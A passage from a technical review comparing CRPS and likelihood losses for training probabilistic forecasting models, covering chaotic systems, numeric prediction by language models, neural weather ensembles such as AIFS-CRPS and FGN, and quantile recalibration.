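Brunzema and colleagues then ranked the losses on 18 simulated systems, 13 of them chaotic, using several measures of how well the simulated paths matched the real ones. They used both teacher forcing, where each training prediction starts from the true previous state, and rollout training, where it starts from the model's own previous prediction, as it will in use. The CRPS ranked ahead of the NLL in both. With rollout training, the NLL gave infinite or undefined gradients on every chaotic system, while models trained normally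 with the CRPS on all of them. The two losses differed only in the scoring rule, so the CRPS's bounded gradients made rollout training work on chaotic systems.

The experiments also used recordings from a real robot that balances on a single wheel, where the noise is probably not Gaussian. The table gives medians over test cases.

| Loss | Training | One-step NLL (upper quartile) | One-step CRPS | Error after 100 steps |
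|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | Teacher forcing | −8.30 (−6.07) | 0.340 | 0.403 |
| CRPS | Teacher forcing | −10.68 (−5.49) | 0.248 | 0.200 |
| NLL | Rollouts | −8.01 (5.63) | 0.363 | 0.031 |
| CRPS | Rollouts | −0.66 (43.69) | 0.411 | 0.021 |

With teacher forcing, CRPS training halved the error after 100 steps and even gave a lower median NLL, but the upper quartiles show that its NLL was higher in the worst quarter of cases. The median ignores the size of those losses, while the average NLL, which likelihood training minimises, depends heavily on them. The table therefore doesn't show that CRPS training gave a lower average NLL.

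Rollout training mattered more than the choice of loss, reducing the long-range error about tenfold with either one. With rollout training, switching from the NLL to the CRPS lowered the energy distance, which compares the distribution of simulated paths with the real one, from about 0.22 to about 0.16. The CRPS result was significantly the best of all the losses in a paired Wilcoxon test. The model trained on 40-step rollouts stayed accurate for up to 700 steps. When Brunzema and colleagues lengthened the training rollouts, the NLL diverged beyond 40 steps, while the CRPS was still stable at 100, the longest they tried.

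This made single-step predictions worse. The rollout model trained with the CRPS had a one-step NLL above 43 in a quarter of cases, a sign of severe overconfidence. On several of the simulated systems, its coverage was also worse than that of a competing method that estimates a density from sampled rollouts and computes the likelihood under it. Stronger regularisation of the last layer widened the distributions, so Brunzema and colleagues recommend choosing its strength on held-out data when coverage matters.

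### Sharper forecasts, uncertain calibration

*Noise Titration* (Wang, 2026) reports large gains from the CRPS on chaotic time series. Its forecasting network, Fern, reads 336 past values and outputs a Gaussian over the next 64 or 192, including their correlations. The table shows some of the results. The Lorenz system is a simplified model of atmospheric convection, and the Rössler system is another standard chaotic system. The double well models a particle that noise pushes back and forth between two resting points, and the seasonal series is a noisy cycle.

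| System and horizon | MSE, CRPS-trained | MSE, NLL-trained | Test CRPS, CRPS-trained | Test CRPS, NLL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, 64 | 0.830 | 1.341 | 0.371 | 0.555 |
| Lorenz, 192 | 5.92 | 11.61 | 0.783 | 1.471 |
| Rössler, 64 | 0.0087 | 0.0243 | 0.048 | 0.090 |
| Rössler, 192 | 0.0345 | 0.0159 | 0.078 | 0.071 |
| Double well, 192 | 0.0478 | 0.0628 | 0.123 | 0.144 |
| Seasonal, 192 | 0.0531 | 0.0544 | 0.132 | 0.134 |

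Across eight systems and two horizons, CRPS training did better than likelihood training on both measures in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was the Rössler system at the longer horizon, where CRPS training had more than twice the MSE.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the CRPS version used 8 samples per input in training and 96 in evaluation, while the NLL version used 4 and 32. The plain CRPS estimate from M samples of a perfect forecast is too high by a factor of 1 + 1/M, which is 3% for 32 samples and 1% for 96. If Wang used this estimate, the sample counts alone would account for the small gap on the seasonal series. They can't explain a gap of a third or more on the Lorenz system.

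Wang also trained a simpler version with a likelihood that ignores correlations, using the same sample counts as the CRPS version. Over 14 systems and two horizons, the CRPS version had the lower test CRPS in 23 of 28 cases. The five exceptions were on the Rössler, double-well and Chua (a chaotic electrical circuit) systems, so the large, consistent advantage is specific to the Lorenz family.

Wang concludes that CRPS training gives sharper forecasts but leaves the predicted covariance uncalibrated, both in its directions and in the spread along them. This is plausible because the CRPS scores one number at a time, so unlike the multivariate NLL, it does not directly score how errors in different numbers are correlated.

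Likelihood training did not guarantee calibration here either. The NLL-trained network's 90% intervals covered 90.6% of the double-well observations when Wang added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, but 34% when the standard deviation was 2.

### Numbers from language models

Park and colleagues tried several objectives, including the squared-error reward that collapsed a language model's answers to a single value. Some of the others allow a comparison of the likelihood with the CRPS in two kinds of model.

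The simpler approach uses a small output network on top of the language model to predict a Gaussian, and can be trained with either loss. In the other, the model writes its answer as text, and repeated answers form the distribution. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning of such a model uses a likelihood loss, since it maximises the probability of the digits in the correct answer. Park and colleagues compared this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, where the reward was a score for the whole set of 12 answers.

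Each answer's reward is how much the set's score would worsen without it. Suppose the target is 5 and the three answers are 3, 4 and 8. The CRPS of the set is 0.89. Removing the 3 raises it to 1.00, while removing either the 4 or the 8 raises it to 1.25. The rewards are therefore 0.11, 0.36 and 0.36. The 8 is farthest from the target and would rank last under a squared-error reward, but here it gets the same reward as the 4 because it is the only answer above the target.

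The table shows the accuracy of the average answer, measured by rank correlation for the two computing tasks (higher is better) and by RMSE for the three chemical tasks (lower is better).

| Task | Gaussian output, NLL | Gaussian output, CRPS | Supervised fine-tuning | NLL reward | CRPS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time of code | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Memory use of code | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
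| Hydration energy | 3.389 | 2.866 | 2.755 | 2.368 | 2.360 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.910 | 0.907 | 0.820 | 0.797 | 0.776 |
| Solubility | 0.877 | 0.883 | 0.881 | 0.880 | 0.871 |

With the Gaussian output, neither loss was clearly better. The CRPS did better on three tasks and worse on two, and its largest advantage, on hydration energy, was matched by a large disadvantage on memory use. With sampled answers, the CRPS reward did best on all five tasks. But much of the gain over supervised fine-tuning comes from scoring the answers as a set, since the NLL reward achieved nearly all of the improvement on hydration energy and about half on lipophilicity.

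The test CRPS improved by 1% to 9% on four of the five tasks. It worsened on predicting the running time of code, from 0.307 with supervised fine-tuning to 0.339 with CRPS training, although the average answer became more accurate. The standard deviation of the answers had dropped from 0.014 to 0.005 milliseconds, and a narrow distribution scores well on most programs but very badly on the few whose running time falls outside it. When Park and colleagues left out the worst 2% of cases, the CRPS-trained model was slightly ahead.

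Training on the CRPS produced a worse CRPS here. The plain estimate that Park and colleagues used rewards spread too little, but with 12 answers and a Gaussian target this bias makes the spread only about 15% too small. The spread shrank by almost two thirds, so there must be other causes. They cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning tends to reduce the diversity of a language model's output.

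### A case where the likelihood wins

*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that likelihood did better than the CRPS, even in a comparison whose design favoured the CRPS. The language model writes each number with a fixed number of digits, most significant first, so the digit probabilities define a distribution over all the numbers it could write.

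This means cumulative probabilities take little computation. For three-digit numbers, the probability of a value up to 237 is the sum of three parts: the probability that the first digit is 0 or 1, the probability that it is 2 and the second digit is below 3, and the probability that the number starts with 23 and ends in 7 or less. One pass through the model gives all the digit probabilities needed. The CRPS is a sum of squared gaps over every possible threshold, and Yan and colleagues get an unbiased estimate of it from two randomly chosen thresholds per observation, without sampling answers.

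The test used 8,000 training examples drawn from a known distribution with two peaks, on a grid of 10,000 values between −2 and 2. Yan and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with each loss for 2,250 updates, using three random seeds. For every loss, they kept the checkpoint with the best CRPS on validation data, which should favor the CRPS-trained model, if any.

| Training loss | Test CRPS |
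|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the digits (likelihood) | 0.2165 |
| CRPS at two sampled thresholds | 0.2197 |
| Logarithmic loss at two sampled thresholds | 0.2219 |

Cross-entropy also had the lowest test NLL and the smallest distance from the true distribution. The 1.5% difference in CRPS, or 0.0032, is large relative to the part of the score a model can improve, because most of the score is irreducible noise. In a shorter run on the same task, the cross-entropy model's excess CRPS, the part above that noise, was about 0.0038.

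The reason is probably the sampling. Cross-entropy uses all four digits of every observation, while the sampled CRPS uses only two of 9,999 thresholds each time, so its gradients are correct on average but noisy. A distribution over digits can also take any shape on the grid, so there was no poorly chosen distribution family for the CRPS to compensate for. Its robustness helped little because the labels were clean and synthetic.

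### Overfitting that the CRPS hardly registers

The choice of test metric can hide a difference between two networks. Dumbre and Dube (2026), in *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse*, trained a mixture density network to predict how a particle detector measures a jet (a spray of particles from a collision), given the quark or gluon that started it. They used about 10.8 million simulated pairs. After the best epoch, the network's likelihood on held-out data got worse, while its CRPS barely changed. They conclude that a flat CRPS does not rule out overfitting.

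They did not train a second network on the CRPS, so this result is about evaluation. It is still relevant to the comparison, because the CRPS would have given almost no signal for early stopping.

The CRPS is insensitive to overconfidence in this task because the input has little predictive value for most of the targets. Dumbre and Dube measure skill as the percentage by which a forecast's CRPS improves on that of the overall distribution of outcomes, which is equivalent to the climatological forecaster. They estimated the best achievable skill from the outcomes of the most similar training examples. It was about 29% for the jet's mass, but only 3.5% for its momentum and 2.2% and 1.3% for the two angles. For the second angle, even ignoring the input entirely would raise the CRPS by only about 1.3%, and moderate overconfidence changes it by a fraction of that.

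The NLL reacts more strongly than the CRPS because a few observations where the predicted density is very low can dominate its average. A rising NLL therefore means that some forecasts are overconfident, but not necessarily that the forecasts are worse overall. Models with similar CRPS values can also differ in other ways. The mixture network and a flow-based generative model had almost identical CRPS values, but the mixture network reproduced the overall distribution of every target less accurately.

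### Output family, data and tuning

When the assumed family of distributions is wrong, training with the two losses gives different distributions within that family, as in the example of a Gaussian fitted to data with 5% outliers. Much of the advantage of the CRPS on moving systems comes from this difference, because a single noise level cannot describe both the well-fitted and the badly fitted stretches.

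Changing the family of output distributions can matter more than changing the loss. Yan and colleagues trained three types of output with the same likelihood loss to predict the running time of code. A timeout had stopped 45% of the training programs. The test CRPS was 0.0083 milliseconds for the digit output, 0.0090 for a histogram with 256 bins, and 0.0114 for a mixture of five Gaussians. The mixture's CRPS was 38% higher than the digit output's, compared with a 1.5% difference between losses in their other experiment, though this comparison is rough because the tasks differ. On a logarithmic scale, which gives long running times less influence, the gap between outputs was 11%.

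The amount of data should also matter, because maximum likelihood estimates a correctly specified Gaussian more efficiently than minimizing CRPS does. This advantage should help most on small, clean datasets, but none of these experiments varied the size of the training set while comparing the two losses. Flexible networks also tend to overfit small datasets, which can easily outweigh a difference in statistical efficiency. On the barium titanate data, which had only 1,458 structures, training with likelihood did much worse than training with CRPS.

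Tuning is the least controlled factor. Brunzema and colleagues gave every loss the same regularisation strength, and Yan and colleagues used one learning rate throughout without tuning it. Shared settings isolate the effect of the loss, but they can put a loss that needs different settings at a disadvantage. Rudenko and colleagues tuned each objective separately in their tabular study, and their results agree in direction with most of those above, since quantile losses did clearly better than MSE and the Gaussian NLL did not. When two losses share untuned settings, a gap of one or two percent is weak evidence that one is better.

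## What does CRPS training do for models that predict whole fields, such as weather?

A weather model predicts fields, meaning values such as wind speed or temperature at every point on a map. The first neural weather models were trained with squared error, which teaches a network to predict the mean at each point. When many different storms are possible, the mean doesn't look like a real storm.

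Suppose a storm will raise the wind speed by 30 m/s in one of ten districts, each equally likely. The mean increase is 3 m/s in every district, which matches none of the possible outcomes. The table shows the expected losses, summed over the districts.

| Forecast | Squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s in every district | 810 | 54 |
| A storm in one chosen district | 1,620 | 54 |
| No storm | 900 | 30 |
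| Ensemble, each member with a storm in a random district | 1,620 per member | 27 |

Squared error favours a blurred forecast because it penalises a misplaced storm twice, once where the forecast put it and once where it struck. Forecasters call this the double penalty. The CRPS instead favours an ensemble in which every member contains a full-strength storm.

The blur grows as the forecast reaches further ahead and more outcomes become possible. In 2024, Lang and colleagues showed that AIFS, the neural weather model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), steadily lost small-scale detail over a ten-day forecast when trained with squared error. Early attempts to add uncertainty combined several networks trained this way, but the ensembles had too little spread, like the regression ensembles trained with MSE.

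### One network, many forecasts

AIFS-CRPS, the version of AIFS trained with the CRPS, takes random noise as an extra input. For each ensemble member, the network draws fresh Gaussian noise, and a small subnetwork turns it into numbers that rescale and shift the values inside the main network's layers. Training compares a few members with the weather that followed:

```
for each batch (x, y):       # weather now, weather six hours later
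    members = [network(x, new_noise()) for m in 1..M]
    loss = 0
    for each variable v and grid point g:
        loss += weight[v, g] * almost_fair_crps(members[v, g], y[v, g])
    take one gradient step on loss
```

Because the CRPS rewards distance between members, the network learns to use the noise to make the members differ wherever the weather is hard to predict. Each member can stay sharp because individual forecasts no longer have to match the average.

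A 15-day forecast is a rollout of 60 steps, with new noise at each step. Lang and colleagues trained the model first on single steps and then on rollouts of up to 12 steps, or three days.

CRPS training is slow because every update needs several forecasts. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026), which used four forecasts per update, describes it as several times slower than training a model that makes one forecast. But the loss substantially reduced the over-smoothing of the model's rainfall maps.

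### Skill, spread and cost

Forecasters usually check an ensemble's calibration with the spread–skill ratio, which is the ensemble's standard deviation divided by the RMSE of its mean. For a calibrated ensemble the ratio is close to 1, and a lower value means overconfidence. Like pooled coverage, the ratio can miss errors that cancel out.

Lang and colleagues compared 50-member AIFS-CRPS forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over eight months of 2024. AIFS-CRPS was 5% to 20% better for most variables above the surface, but often worse in the stratosphere, which had little weight in the loss. Outside the tropics, its spread was often larger than its error, probably because of the initial conditions rather than the loss. The forecasts started from the physics-based ensemble's initial conditions, which include extra perturbations that widen that ensemble. In early tests with altered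 perturbations, spread and error matched better.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced FGN, a Google DeepMind model that combines four separately trained networks. Each is trained with the fair CRPS, using ensembles of only two members. The paper compared FGN with GenCast, DeepMind's earlier diffusion model, which produces each forecast step by removing noise from a random field over many network evaluations. On forecasts for 2023, FGN had a lower CRPS for 99.9% of combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, by 6.5% on average. Its spread–skill ratio was close to 1 throughout. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks three to five days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's forecasts made a day later.

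Part of FGN's gain over GenCast comes from its larger networks rather than the loss, since each has about three times as many parameters as GenCast. But a smaller, single-network version trained only on single-step forecasts still beat GenCast almost everywhere.

DeepMind has since built a dedicated cyclone model, also trained by minimising the CRPS. Its training data combine global weather fields with the recorded tracks and strengths of past storms. Google's publication list puts the *Nature* paper on the model under FGN. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which announced the model's open release in August, says it can give an extra day of warning.

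In *U-Cast*, Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026) try to reduce the compute needed for training. They first train a U-Net, an ordinary image network, to make a single forecast, using the absolute error as the loss. This stage needs only one forecast per update. They then fine-tune the network briefly with the fair CRPS and two ensemble members. The two stages use the same kind of loss, because the CRPS of a single forecast is its absolute error. The members differ because dropout switches off a random 10% of the network's internal values. Earlier weather models with dropout were overconfident, which Rühling Cachay and colleagues attribute to losses that did not reward spread.

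Fine-tuning took 15% of the computing budget. Training with the CRPS from the start, on the same total budget, gave a 3.4% worse validation CRPS for temperature 12 hours ahead. The saving also depends on the optimiser. Replacing Muon, a recent method, with the common AdamW worsened the CRPS by up to 15% for forecasts one to three days ahead.

The table includes Astra, Choi and Hong's quarter-degree model. A quarter of a degree is about 30 km, and 1.5 degrees is about 170 km. The hardware and test years differ, so the computing requirements are only roughly comparable.

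| Model | Grid | Training | One 15-day member | Average CRPS | Spread against error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS-CRPS | 0.25° | 896 GPU-days | 4 minutes | 5–20% below the physics-based ensemble for most upper-air variables | Often too wide outside the tropics |
| FGN | 0.25° | 4 × 490 TPU-days | Under 1 minute | 6.5% below GenCast | Ratio close to 1 |
| U-Cast, four fine-tuned networks | 1.5° | 11.8 GPU-days | About 1 second | 5.0% below the physics-based ensemble, 0.2% below GenCast | Slightly too narrow, ratio mostly above 0.85 |
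| Astra | 0.25° | 19 GPU-days | 36 seconds | 7.1% below the physics-based ensemble, equal to GenCast | Ratio rises from 0.90 on day 1 to 1.00 on day 15 |

Generating one ensemble member took 36 seconds with Astra and 37.5 minutes with GenCast on the same graphics card. U-Cast needs little compute partly because its grid is coarse, with 1/36 as many points as a quarter-degree grid. Its forecasts also have artefacts near the poles and become unstable beyond about 20 days, problems that the average CRPS doesn't show.

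A good ratio of spread to error over the forecast range used in training may not hold for longer forecasts. *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition* (Kent and Turner, 2026) trained models of fluid flow with the CRPS and found ratios close to 1 over the training range in several experiments. On longer forecasts and noisy data, the spread could become too small or too large.

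### Right at every point, wrong as a map

The CRPS in these models scores each grid point separately, so it depends only on the marginal distribution at each point.

Suppose two neighbouring towns will either both get 10 mm of rain or both stay dry, with equal probability. Three forecasts give each town a 50% chance of rain. The table compares their expected CRPS with their energy score, which scores rainfall in the two towns as one vector. The energy score replaces the absolute difference in the distance form of the CRPS with the Euclidean distance, giving E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖.

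| Forecast | CRPS, both towns added | Energy score | Predicted chance of 20 mm in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wet or both dry (correct) | 5 | 3.54 | 50% |
| Each town independent | 5 | 4.27 | 25% |
| Always one wet and one dry | 5 | 6.46 | 0% |

All three forecasts have the same CRPS, but only one of them is useful to someone managing a river that drains both towns.

*A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* gives a version of this problem for fields. The target is a sine wave of known wavelength and random position, and the forecasts are randomly positioned sine waves of other wavelengths. At any one point, all these waves have the same distribution of values, so the fair CRPS was the same for every forecast wavelength.

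In weather models, the usual problem is too much fine detail, the opposite of blurring. Lang and colleagues found that in early versions of AIFS-CRPS, the contour lines of smooth pressure fields became wiggly after many steps. Such noise barely changes the point-by-point score. If a network adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the forecast spread, the total spread rises by only 0.125%. The expected CRPS then rises by about 2 × 10⁻⁷σ, using the earlier approximation of 0.14σt² for a small relative error t.

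Part of the noise accumulated because the network predicts the change from the previous state, so errors in that state carry over into the next step. Lang and colleagues reduced this buildup by smoothing the previous state before adding the predicted change, which almost stabilised the fields without changing the loss.

### Why shared noise helps

Despite this limit, FGN predicts joint behaviour well. Alet and colleagues averaged forecasts over regions 120 to 3,828 km wide and scored the averages, which is like scoring the total rain in the two towns. FGN's CRPS was 8.7% lower than GenCast's on the averages and 7.5% lower on regional maxima, although only GenCast is trained on the joint distribution. FGN was also 4.8% better on wind speed, which depends on how the two wind components vary together.

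Alet and colleagues explain this by the way noise enters the network. Each ensemble member receives one vector of 32 random numbers, which affects every layer and every location through the same weights. FGN outputs 87 million numbers, but for a given input they can vary in only 32 independent ways, so the model can't give each location its own random draw. They speculate that under this constraint, the easiest way to get every marginal distribution right is to learn how the locations depend on one another.

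Shared noise doesn't guarantee the right dependence between locations. A network with a single random number could make both towns wet when the number is positive, or make the first wet when it is positive and the second wet when it is negative, and the CRPS would be just as good. The network's structure favours the first solution, since nearby points share most of their inputs and all of their weights. This works for rain in adjacent towns, but it is less clear why it should work for places whose weather is negatively correlated.

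The constraint may also be too tight. Some FGN humidity forecasts contain a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the network's internal mesh, and Alet and colleagues suggest that a slightly longer noise vector might remove it. One of their training runs also produced unstable forecasts, so they replaced it with a new run.

### Scoring more than single points

Another approach is to change the loss so that it covers more than one point at a time.

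The multi-scale loss smooths each field, then applies the CRPS separately to the smooth part and to the detail that smoothing removed. In the sine-wave example, a three-scale version of the loss was lowest at the correct wavelength. A two-scale version of AIFS-CRPS had the same forecast skill as the ordinary one and more realistic small-scale variation, with very little extra computation. It still did not match the observed variation at the smallest scales.

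Spectral losses decompose the field into waves and score each wave's coefficient, a complex number that encodes the wave's amplitude and position. Scoring only the coefficient's magnitude constrains the amplitude, while an energy score on the full coefficient also penalises waves in the wrong place. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) weights the point-by-point CRPS by 0.9 and the spectral energy score by 0.1. Without the spectral term, the same model had too much small-scale variation in rainfall and visibly noisier pressure fields.

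*High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) uses a similar combination for a regional model with a 2.5 km grid. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) trains a global model with a loss that also has a spectral term, and reports realistic spectra for forecasts of up to 60 days.

The CRPS can also be applied to values inside a network. Choi and Hong feed Astra's forecasts into a frozen copy of Astra and score the copy's internal values. Each of these values combines several variables and neighbouring locations, so the score depends on how they vary together. Astra takes its four latest states as input, so a forecast for 12 hours ahead affects the copy's inputs for steps up to 30 hours ahead. Generating two steps therefore provides training signals that would otherwise require five. In a smaller network, adding this term lowered the CRPS by 3.0% for the same training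 time.

The energy score can also replace the CRPS altogether. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, trained a one-degree version of AIFS-CRPS with three losses: the almost-fair CRPS, an energy score over the whole globe computed separately for each variable, and a local energy score computed for each grid point together with its 16 nearest neighbours. Because the local score can't detect wrong dependence between distant places, they added the global score to it with a weight of 0.1, which makes the combination strictly proper.

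Forecast skill was broadly similar with the CRPS, the local energy score and the global energy score. In the tropics, the local energy score did somewhat better than the CRPS and the global one somewhat worse. One possible reason is that the gradient of a Euclidean distance is proportional to the error at each point, so training with a global score mainly reduces errors in regions where they are large. Errors are smaller in the tropics, where temperature and pressure vary less.

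In a second set of experiments, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield compared 12 loss configurations and found that every loss that treated scale explicitly made the fields more realistic. They think the largest differences between these configurations come from how they weight each scale. All these losses handle one variable at a time, so none of them directly scores the relation between variables such as wind and pressure.

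### CRPS against flow matching

Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, learns the joint distribution of a whole field. The network learns a velocity that gradually moves a random field towards a realistic one, and generates a sample by following this velocity over many small steps. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) compared flow matching with CRPS training on four simulated systems, each on a 64 × 64 grid.

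Both methods trained a transformer with about 80 million parameters for 94 GPU-hours. The CRPS model produced eight ensemble members per training update and worked on the fields directly. The flow model worked on fields compressed by a separate network, as is usual for large problems, and took 50 steps per sample. The simulators were deterministic, so nearly all the uncertainty was epistemic.

The table shows results for a single prediction of the next four time steps. Coverage error is the average gap between nominal and observed coverage, and RMSE is relative to the variation in the data.

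| System | RMSE, CRPS | RMSE, flow | Coverage error, CRPS | Coverage error, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting and diffusing vortices | 0.00018 | 0.00022 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Buoyant fluid | 0.0056 | 0.0087 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Reacting chemicals | 0.0011 | 0.0013 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Quantum fluid | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

CRPS training was more accurate on all four systems and much better calibrated on the two fluids. Both methods were overconfident on the chemical system. When the models ran for 100 steps on their own predictions, coverage usually got worse for both methods, and CRPS training's advantage became more consistent.

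The CRPS model took about 15 milliseconds to generate a sample, while the flow model took about 680. However, each pass through the training data took about seven times as long for the CRPS model.

Much of the calibration gap seems to come from compression rather than the loss. When Greenbury and colleagues trained the flow model on uncompressed fields, its coverage was comparable to the CRPS model's, though sampling was still far slower. Compression did not noticeably harm the CRPS model. The practical advantage of the CRPS is thus that it keeps computation manageable without compression, and tolerates compression where it is unavoidable.

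### When the loss improves and the coverage doesn't

In some of Greenbury and colleagues' CRPS runs, coverage got worse while the validation loss was still falling. They describe this as a drift towards a model trained with absolute error, whose ensemble members are nearly identical.

For example, suppose a model has Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 and predicts that spread correctly, so its expected CRPS is 0.564. After more training, the standard deviation of the errors falls to 0.9, but the predicted spread falls to 0.45, half of what it should be. The validation CRPS improves by almost 3%, to 0.549, while the coverage of the 90% intervals falls from 90% to 59%.

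Greenbury and colleagues therefore used the Winkler score to choose which saved version of each CRPS model to keep. For an interval that should contain the target with probability 1 − α, this score is the interval's width plus, when the target falls outside, 2/α times its distance from the interval. For the 90% intervals in the Gaussian example, the score rises by 37%, from 4.12 to 5.64. Choosing by the Winkler score gave coverage comparable to or better than choosing by the validation loss. But this rule rewards coverage, so the coverage figures for the CRPS models partly reflect the selection, whereas the flow models used the final version of each run.

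### Joining CRPS and diffusion

Astra is trained in two stages. The first uses MeanFlow, a form of flow matching that produces a sample in a single network evaluation, and the second uses the CRPS.

*Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) combines diffusion and CRPS training in one loss. The motivation was that plain CRPS training overfit when a network had to forecast three or five days ahead in a single step. Validation loss improved at first, then worsened while training loss kept falling. This overfitting was mostly absent at 12 hours and one day.

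Their remedy gives the network a hint during training, a noisy version of the very field it has to predict. The noise level t varies at random between 0 and 1:

```
t       = uniform random number in (0, 1)
y_t     = (1 - t) * y + t * random_field()
members = [network(x, y_t, t, new_noise()) for m in 1..M]
loss    = fair_crps(members, y)
```

At t = 1 the hint is pure noise, so the task is the ordinary forecast, and training only at t = 1 is standard CRPS training. At smaller t the hint leaves less ambiguity about the future, which makes it easier for the network to learn how the present relates to the future. When forecasting, the network always runs at t = 1, so each forecast step still takes one evaluation. An ordinary diffusion model also removes noise from a corrupted field, but it is trained with squared error, so it outputs the mean of the possible clean fields and needs many small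 steps to produce a sharp field.

The table shows how much the new loss changed the CRPS of forecasts made in one step, for two network designs.

| Design | 12 hours | 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGN | −0.8% | −1.8% | −9.4% | −7.0% |
| FourCastNet 3 | −0.1% | −2.6% | −8.1% | −6.9% |

The new loss gives large gains when the model forecasts in one long step, a setting few forecasters would choose. With the FGN design, a single three-day step had a normalised CRPS of 0.187 with the plain CRPS and 0.169 with the new loss. Six 12-hour steps scored 0.142 with either loss, so short steps were still better.

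At larger scale, with 84 variables on a 1.5-degree grid, the gains were smaller but widespread. The new loss lowered the CRPS in 94% of combinations of variable and lead time for MOSAIC, which was trained from scratch, and in 82% for U-Cast, where it affected only the short fine-tuning stage. Spread–skill ratios moved closer to 1 in both models.

The new loss made more difference on data from a source not used in training. Park, Nam and colleagues ran the MOSAIC models, which were trained on ERA5 (ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather), on the centre's operational data without retraining. On ERA5, both versions had a lower CRPS than the physics-based ensemble in at least 99% of cases. On the operational data, that share fell to 58% with the plain CRPS and 87% with the new loss.

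## Is recalibration still needed after training with a better loss?

Recalibration is usually still needed. The NLL and the CRPS are lowest at the true distribution, which is calibrated, but a network trained on a limited sample rarely learns that distribution.

One reason recalibration is still needed is overfitting. Camporeale and Carè illustrate it with 1,000 synthetic points whose true noise level they know. They start with the correct standard deviation at every point, then gradually move each one towards the size of that point's own error. The NLL falls from 0.45 to 0.07 while calibration gets steadily worse. A large network can fit its predicted standard deviations to its training errors in the same way, which is why the jointly trained networks in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* had extremely poor NLLs until the predicted variances were rescaled on held-out data.

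A wrong output family causes miscalibration even with unlimited data. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each outcome is normal with a known mean and a standard deviation of 1. The model is a weighted average of two imperfect forecasts. The first mixes the true distribution with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random, but is still calibrated overall. The second is correct above the mean but twice as spread out below it.

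Maximum likelihood on 100,000 outcomes gave the first forecast a weight of 72% in the combination. The combined forecast was miscalibrated, with an average NLL of 1.52. The first forecast alone was calibrated, but its average NLL was slightly higher, at 1.53, because NLL also rewards sharpness.

### How far off are uncorrected networks?

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, tested three kinds of network on 57 tabular datasets. Two predicted a mixture of three Gaussians, one trained with the NLL and the other with the CRPS. The third predicted 64 quantiles and was also trained with the CRPS.

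They used a quantile-based calibration error, which is above zero on a finite test set even for a perfectly calibrated model. For each dataset, they therefore simulated such a model's average error 10,000 times and counted how many of the simulated errors were at least as large as the network's.

For the likelihood-trained mixture, the paper reports a p-value of zero on most of the 57 datasets, based on 10,000 simulations. It then says that the test rejects calibration on 11 datasets, at a threshold of 0.01 after Holm's correction for 57 tests. These statements conflict. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.01/57, or about 0.00018, and the later ones with larger thresholds. A p-value of zero is below all of these thresholds, and so is 0.0001, the most cautious reading of a zero from 10,000 simulations. The test must therefore have rejected calibration on at least 29 datasets.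 Eleven may be the number of datasets on which the test did not reject calibration, but *Distribution-Free and Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty in Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Dheur, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, repeats the sentence unchanged.

Across the datasets, the likelihood-trained mixture was the best calibrated of the three uncorrected models, followed by the CRPS-trained mixture and then the quantile network. Each mixture ranked first on the score it was trained with. The order of the two mixtures is the reverse of what Kellner and Ceriotti found on barium titanate, probably because likelihood training of a mixture seldom fails on ordinary tabular data. The quantile network was also trained with the CRPS, so its last place is better explained by the form of its output than by the loss.

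### Recalibrating the quantiles

Quantile recalibration, which Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon proposed in 2018, leaves the trained network alone and relabels its quantiles. Suppose a network predicts table lengths, and nine readings that it never saw in training have these PIT values, in order:

0.02, 0.04, 0.11, 0.30, 0.52, 0.71, 0.90, 0.96, 0.99.

A calibrated network would spread them roughly evenly. These crowd towards both ends, so the predicted distributions are too narrow.

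The corrected 90% quantile uses the ninth value, 0.99, because there are nine readings and 0.9 × (9 + 1) = 9. The network's 99% quantile therefore replaces its 90% quantile. Likewise, the first value is 0.02, so the network's 2% quantile replaces its 10% quantile. For a new table with a predicted mean of 150 cm and standard deviation of 1 cm, this widens the central 80% interval from 148.7–151.3 cm to 147.9–152.3 cm. A table with a predicted standard deviation of 3 cm gets an interval three times as wide, so the correction preserves the network's predictions of which tables are harder to measure.

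If the new reading is exchangeable with the nine old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its PIT value is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. Its PIT value is the highest one time in ten, so the reading lies below the corrected 90% quantile with probability exactly 0.9, however bad the network is.

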